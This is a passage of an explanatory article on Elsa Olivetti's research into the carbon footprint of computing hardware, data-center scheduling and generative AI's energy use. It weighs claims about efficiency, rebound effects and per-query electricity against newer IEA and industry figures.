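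Comparison may still be possible in principle. In *Development of metrics for streamlined life cycle assessments*, a thesis that Olivetti supervised, Alcaraz Ochoa (2016) developed ways to judge when an analyst has enough data to distinguish two designs, and what more data would cost, and tested them on tablets, focusing on their chips. A company can also use PAIA to compare products within its own range, where the assumptions are the same. PAIA now has roughly the role ITI wanted for it, since companies can use it to meet the reporting criteria of EPEAT, the broader environmental label that ITI recommended to the EPA.

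### The sunk carbon fallacy

Olivetti's more recent work on computing looks at how data centers should use such estimates. Most data centers have a mix of old and new servers, and software decides which server runs each job. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, a 2024 conference paper by Bashir, Gohil and five colleagues, including Olivetti, argues that a popular way of making this choice can increase emissions.

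The method uses a metric called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI):

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the electricity the job uses, and I is the emissions per unit of electricity, so E × I gives the operational emissions. M is the job's share of the server's embodied emissions, based on how long the job runs and how much of the server it uses. R is the functional unit, the amount of service used to compare two options, such as one answered search query.

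The problem is M, the emissions from making the servers. By the time a job arrives, the data center has already bought all its servers, and leaving one idle doesn't undo those emissions. The scheduler can only change the emissions from electricity, so only those should affect its decisions. Including M is an example of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting past, unrecoverable costs affect a decision.

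The team's example compares a server with a 2019 processor to one with a 2023 processor. Making the newer processor caused more emissions, but it uses about a third less electricity for the same work. The figures below are in grams of carbon dioxide per point of benchmark performance for a year of work. The team estimated the embodied emissions with a research version of PAIA's chip tool.

| | Older server | Newer server |
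|---|---|---|
| Embodied emissions | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Operational emissions | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SCI | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Data center's total if the job runs here | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The older server has the better SCI score. But the data center owns both servers, so its total includes the embodied emissions of both, whichever one it uses. Running the job on the older server makes that total 24% higher than running it on the newer one.

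The example assumes Swedish electricity, which is among the cleanest in the world. If the electricity were only 30% dirtier, the newer server would get the better SCI score and the problem would disappear. But the estimates cover only the processors, which account for most of a server's electricity but only a small part of its embodied emissions. Counting the whole server would make the embodied share larger, so the same mistake could happen on dirtier grids too.

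The team also looked at 740 servers in an MIT data center. The newest type was the second most efficient but ranked seventh out of 15 by SCI. Choosing servers by SCI raised the total by nearly 30% at worst. The increase depended on how busy the data center was, because the choice of server makes no difference when all of them are running or none are. The increase was above 5% when the data center was between 27% and 78% full, and typically above 10% under another way of spreading embodied emissions over the years.

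The direction of the result is more convincing than the 30% figure. These servers were 9.5 years old on average, and some were 17. A company that replaces its servers every five years would have less variety among them and probably a smaller problem. The team also assigned each job to a server once, using a list of jobs from 2016, and didn't simulate jobs starting and finishing over a year.

Bashir and colleagues still see a use for SCI when a data center is replacing servers, because making the new ones can still be avoided. Once the new servers are in place, they would have the scheduler use the most efficient servers first and save the old ones for peak demand.

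This separation is less clear in the long run. If a cloud provider's newest servers are always full, it may buy more of them, so scheduling decisions can affect later embodied emissions. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) proposes billing users for the electricity each job uses and for part of the machine's embodied emissions, with the embodied charge falling as the machine ages. This may divide responsibility fairly, but it could also push users toward old, inefficient machines.

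### Servers and AI chips since 2025

In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), Google researchers published what they believe is the first estimate of the emissions from manufacturing AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. They also measured the electricity use of many of these chips in Google's data centers. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, they reported that running the hardware caused 70% to 90% of its lifetime emissions. A 2021 study had concluded from the environmental reports of Facebook and Google that construction and manufacturing caused most of cloud companies' emissions. The two results probably differ partly because companies often count the renewable energy they buy as a reduction in their operational emissions.

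Even if operation accounts for most of the footprint, its emissions are uncertain too. In *Schrödinger's Carbon*, another thesis that Olivetti supervised, Xia (2025) applies PAIA's approach to the electricity that servers use when they run AI models. Most estimates give a single average, but Xia calculates a full range of outcomes and measures how much of the spread comes from where and when the server runs, how a company deploys it and what kind of computation it does. Working separately, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) do something similar for chip manufacturing in *CarbonClarity*, using ranges for the energy and gases a factory uses and the proportion of its chips that work.

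ADEME, the French environment agency, took AI chips apart to see what was in them. It reported in *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the main chip and its memory caused most of the environmental impact, followed by the heat sink on cards that have one. For Nvidia's widely used A100, the detailed analysis changed the rough estimate of the carbon footprint by less than 2%, but it changed other results, especially for the use of minerals and metals, by as much as 33%. PAIA's published footprints cover only carbon, though Olivetti told Intel that the method could be extended to water and other kinds of damage.

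## What does Olivetti argue about generative AI, and how well does it hold up?

*The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (Bashir, Donti and colleagues, 2024), which Olivetti co-wrote, considers both the technology's effects on the climate and what people gain from using it, which a carbon footprint leaves out. Published in March 2024, the paper argues that the industry was expanding without properly accounting for the harm it does. The work was funded by a seed grant from MIT, whose president and provost had offered money in the fall of 2023 to researchers who would write about generative AI's effects on society, and chose 27 teams in the first round, according to MIT's *Considering the Environmental Impacts of Generative AI to Spark Responsible Development* (2024).

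The paper has eight authors. Noman Bashir, then a postdoctoral fellow at the MCSC, is listed first, and Olivetti, the senior author, is listed last. The others include specialists in power grids, chips and cloud computing. The paper is a commentary, and its figures come from other people's research. The eight make their claims jointly, so it is hard to say which are Olivetti's, although the method they propose comes from life cycle assessment, Olivetti's field.

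Olivetti's statements are milder than Bashir's. Zewe (2025) quoted both in *Explained*, an MIT News article. Bashir said that the demand for new data centers "cannot be met in a sustainable way." Olivetti said that the technology had improved so fast that "we haven't had a chance to catch up" in measuring the tradeoffs.

### Why efficiency may not cut energy use

The paper gives four reasons for generative AI's rapid growth: the benefits people expect from it, the concentration of money and chips in a few companies, light regulation, and better efficiency. A more efficient chip or model makes each answer cheaper, so people ask for more answers and companies put AI into products where it used to cost too much. This extra use, called the rebound effect, cancels some or all of the expected saving. If energy per task falls to a tenth and people run 15 times as many tasks, total energy use rises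 by half.

Olivetti had already made this point about consumption in general on Intel's podcast, saying that when manufacturing or energy use becomes more efficient, "we use those cost savings to acquire more." Olivetti wanted more companies to sell services instead of products, so that people could live better without using more materials.

The paper's main evidence is the electricity use of the world's data centers, which rose only from 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to 204 in 2018, while their capacity grew sixfold. The figure for 2022, 460 TWh, makes it look as if efficiency suddenly stopped keeping up, but it comes from an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that also covers cryptocurrencies, as the agency's text in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) shows. Without cryptocurrency mining and data networks, the 2022 figure is 240 to 340 TWh, according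 to *World Energy Outlook 2024*, a summary from the refrigeration institute IIR. That would make the rise since 2018 between 18% and 67%, instead of 125%.

The record from 2010 to 2018 also weakens the paper's argument somewhat. Efficiency gains offset nearly all of a sixfold expansion in those years, so a rebound large enough to wipe out the savings isn't inevitable.

Olivetti and her co-authors conclude that someone should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of generative AI. They call a halt to its development "impractical", citing a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in large AI experiments, but they would like a slower and more deliberate pace. They still want engineers to make AI more efficient, but they object to relying on efficiency alone.

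### The web-search example

The proposed framework has three parts: boundaries, baselines and scenarios, and an inventory of data. The paper sketches how it would apply to web search, using an imaginary AI model called SearchAId.

The analyst first sets the boundaries of the study, which are what to count, where and over what period. For AI search, the functional unit is the result of one search. Because the technology changes so quickly, Olivetti and her coauthors recommend studying short periods and revisiting that choice often. Deciding how far to follow the consequences is harder. They would include possible competition with other electricity users and possible job losses, and would have the analyst ask what AI search has displaced.

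The baseline is what people did before, here an ordinary Google search on standard processors. In the scenario, the same person asks SearchAId, which runs on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. An analyst could add scenarios with other models.

The inventory then adds up the energy, carbon and water for each option:

- answering the query
- developing and training the model, or indexing the web for the ordinary search engine, spread over all the queries it will answer
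- making the hardware and buildings, and disposing of them

To compare the benefits, the analyst can give both systems the same number of queries and see which gives better answers, or set a level of quality and count the queries each system needs to reach it. Experts could judge the quality, or the analyst could look at what users do after getting their results.

The paper doesn't put numbers into the example, but a rough calculation shows that the result depends heavily on which estimate is used. In 2024 the IEA estimated that a Google search uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) and a ChatGPT request 2.9 Wh, as S&P Global reported. On those figures, an AI answer saves electricity only if it replaces ten or more searches. A year later the research group Epoch AI put a ChatGPT query at 0.3 Wh, according to Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*. On that estimate, an AI answer that replaces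 two searches saves electricity. The Google figure is also uncertain because it comes from a 2009 blog post.

### How much does training add to each query?

Training a model takes a lot of electricity before anyone has used it. Scientists from Google and the University of California at Berkeley estimated in 2021 that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and caused about 552 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Zewe compares this to a year's electricity for about 120 American homes. The share that belongs to each query depends on how many queries the model answers:

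| Queries over the model's life | Training electricity per query |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.3 Wh |
| 4.3 billion | 0.3 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.013 Wh |

If answering a query takes 0.3 Wh, training a model uses more electricity than running it until it has answered about 4.3 billion queries. The IEA's 2024 estimate assumed 9 billion web searches a day, so a model that handled all of them would reach that total in about half a day. This supports Bashir's expectation that running generative AI will eventually account for most of its electricity use.

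GPT-3 is an old model, though, and newer ones generally take more energy to train. If a model took 100 times as much energy to train, training would add 1.3 Wh to each query even when spread over 100 billion queries. Olivetti and her coauthors would also count the trial versions that developers train, which the GPT-3 figure leaves out. Bashir told Zewe that companies release new models every few weeks, which leaves less time to spread each model's training energy over queries.

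### Two figures that MIT News blurred

The MIT News article took several figures from the paper and changed the meaning of two. Zewe wrote that the power requirements of North American data centers rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. In the paper, these figures are for capacity under construction. That capacity roughly doubled, which doesn't mean that total demand did.

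Zewe also wrote that the world's data centers were expected to use nearly 1,050 "terawatts" by 2026, enough to rank fifth among countries in electricity use. The unit should be terawatt-hours (TWh), because a terawatt is a rate of use. The paper gives the IEA's range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case of just over 800. Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* described the top of that range as a worst case.

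### Olivetti's 2025 talk

Olivetti returned to the subject in a 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*. The MIT slides describe total AI energy demand as "highly uncertain" but the local impact as "indisputable." They put data centers at about 4.4% of US electricity use in 2023 and note that electric cars, new factories and hydrogen should add to demand.

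Good evidence supports the local half of that claim. Gilbert reports that in 2022 London's government warned housebuilders that three western boroughs would have no new grid connections for 13 years because of data centers nearby. A Norwegian ammunition maker said it couldn't expand because a data center serving TikTok had taken the area's spare electricity. Generative AI did not cause either shortage, but an AI data center would strain a local grid in the same way. The effect on electricity bills is less certain. The IEA finds that new data centers can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where a grid has power to spare.

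The talk proposed research in six areas:

- energy supply, including nuclear plants built together with data centers
- chips, software and computer systems that need less electricity
- managing the load, for example by moving jobs to other times and places
- buildings, cooling and the choice of sites
- market rules and policy
- metrics for comparing the options at each level of a computer system

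Much of this would make AI cheaper to run or easier to power. By the paper's reasoning, that could lead to more AI, so the market rules and metrics may matter as much as the engineering. The slides give a good example of why rules are needed. A data center company that cuts its load to help the grid loses ground to competitors if it acts alone, but companies and consumers both gain if all of them do it. Christopher Knittel, whose work appeared in the talk, has since worked on a study of this question. Dizikes (2026) reported in *How data centers can better manage energy use* that moving much of data centers' consumption to off-peak hours could lower average US energy costs, though the environmental effect would vary by region.

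Olivetti appears to have said little in public about generative AI's energy use in 2026. The agenda for the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *MIT Data Center Day* (2025) lists Olivetti as a speaker on sustainable materials and circular data centers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *2026 Future Energy Systems Center Spring Workshop* (2026) lists a project of hers on data dashboards for decarbonization.

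### What the newest figures say about the argument

The paper's central claim, that efficiency alone won't reduce total energy use, has held up well so far. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50%. Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, which the agency calls the fastest improvement in the history of energy. It still expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, and AI-focused ones to triple their consumption.

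If the tenfold improvement applied to everything AI data centers do, they must have done about 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024, but the number of users only tripled. Much of the remaining increase may come from heavier tasks, because making a video, reasoning at length or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. AI models also became much more capable, and five technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. Nobody knows how much people would have used AI if each task had stayed as expensive. Falling costs surely explain part of the growth, since few people would pay for an agent that works for hours if each task still used as much energy as it did a few years ago. But the paper's stronger suggestion, that a narrow focus on efficiency can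 make the problem worse, remains unproven.

Other researchers at MIT put much more faith in efficiency. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing, says in *Responding to the climate impact of generative AI* (Zewe, 2025) that making models more efficient is "the single-most important thing you can do" about AI's environmental impact. GPUs do 50 to 60% more computation per joule each year, and Thompson's group finds that the gains from better model designs double every eight or nine months. Together, these would be roughly a fourfold improvement a year. Thompson and the paper can both be right, because today's AI use would take far more electricity without these gains, but the gains don't limit how much AI people use.

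The paper's forecast looks too high. Another 17% rise would bring data centers' electricity use to about 570 TWh in 2026. The forecast's base case of just over 800 TWh also included cryptocurrencies, but they would have to use more than 230 TWh to make up the difference. Shortages of chips, equipment and power may partly explain the gap. The paper reported in 2024 that they were already limiting growth, and the IEA reports that they have since worsened and make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

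Bashir also told MIT News that most of the electricity for new data centers would have to come from fossil fuels. That may prove right, though not by a wide margin. Goldman Sachs forecast in August 2025 that fossil fuels would meet about 60% of the increase in demand, adding some 220 million tons of carbon emissions. A Harvard study found that the 400 largest data centers in the United States emitted more than 25 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in the year to April 2025, more than Denmark, according to PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026). They used almost 2% of the country's electricity, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S*.

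### Should people use ChatGPT less?

Gilbert, writing for a policy institute at Cambridge, objects that public debate overstates the importance of individual use. Even at the old estimate of 2.9 Wh per message, running an electric oven for an hour uses as much electricity as 1,379 messages to ChatGPT. At 0.3 Wh, the equivalent would be about 13,000 messages. Gilbert sees little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots and would rather they insulated their homes.

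This is convincing for text questions. The IEA now estimates that answering every conventional web search with a simple AI reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. In 2024 it estimated almost 10 TWh.

However, the paper is about total growth, and we can infer little about that from a small burden per query. The objection does apply to Bashir's complaint to MIT News that users have no incentive to cut back. It is also weaker for newer uses of AI. If an agent's task takes 1,000 times as much energy as a text query, or 300 Wh, then 13 tasks use as much as the oven, and a programmer could run that many in a day.

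The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 3% more than the year before, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centers accounted for about 1.7% of the total and 8% of the increase. Gilbert notes that industry, transportation, appliances and air conditioning will each add more demand than data centers by 2030. But Gilbert also criticizes the waste in training and, much like the paper, wants AI companies to disclose their electricity and water use.

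### Has anyone applied the framework?

It is unclear whether anyone has applied all three parts of the framework to a use of generative AI. The lack of good data is a big obstacle. The paper notes that estimates of data centers' total electricity use in 2018 ranged from about 200 TWh to over 900 TWh, and a fair comparison of two kinds of search would need much more detailed data.

Other researchers have done parts of this work. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, from a team at Google, introduced compute carbon intensity, which is a chip's lifetime emissions divided by the computation it performs. The measure allows a fair comparison of emissions from old and new chips, but it counts useless computation the same as useful computation. Jennifer Turliuk, a lecturer at MIT, and collaborators developed the Net Climate Impact Score, which weighs an AI project's emissions and other environmental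 harms against its possible environmental benefits. This is close to what Olivetti calls for, though it is a separate framework.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy across the economy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. But it also estimates that the economic growth AI brings could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% that year, which might cancel the entire saving. According to Olivetti's paper, estimates of savings tend to be too optimistic when researchers scale them up from individual cases. Olivetti and her co-authors would also ask how much of the saving depends on generative AI, because older kinds of machine learning can already do some of the work, such as monitoring an electrical transformer for signs of failure.
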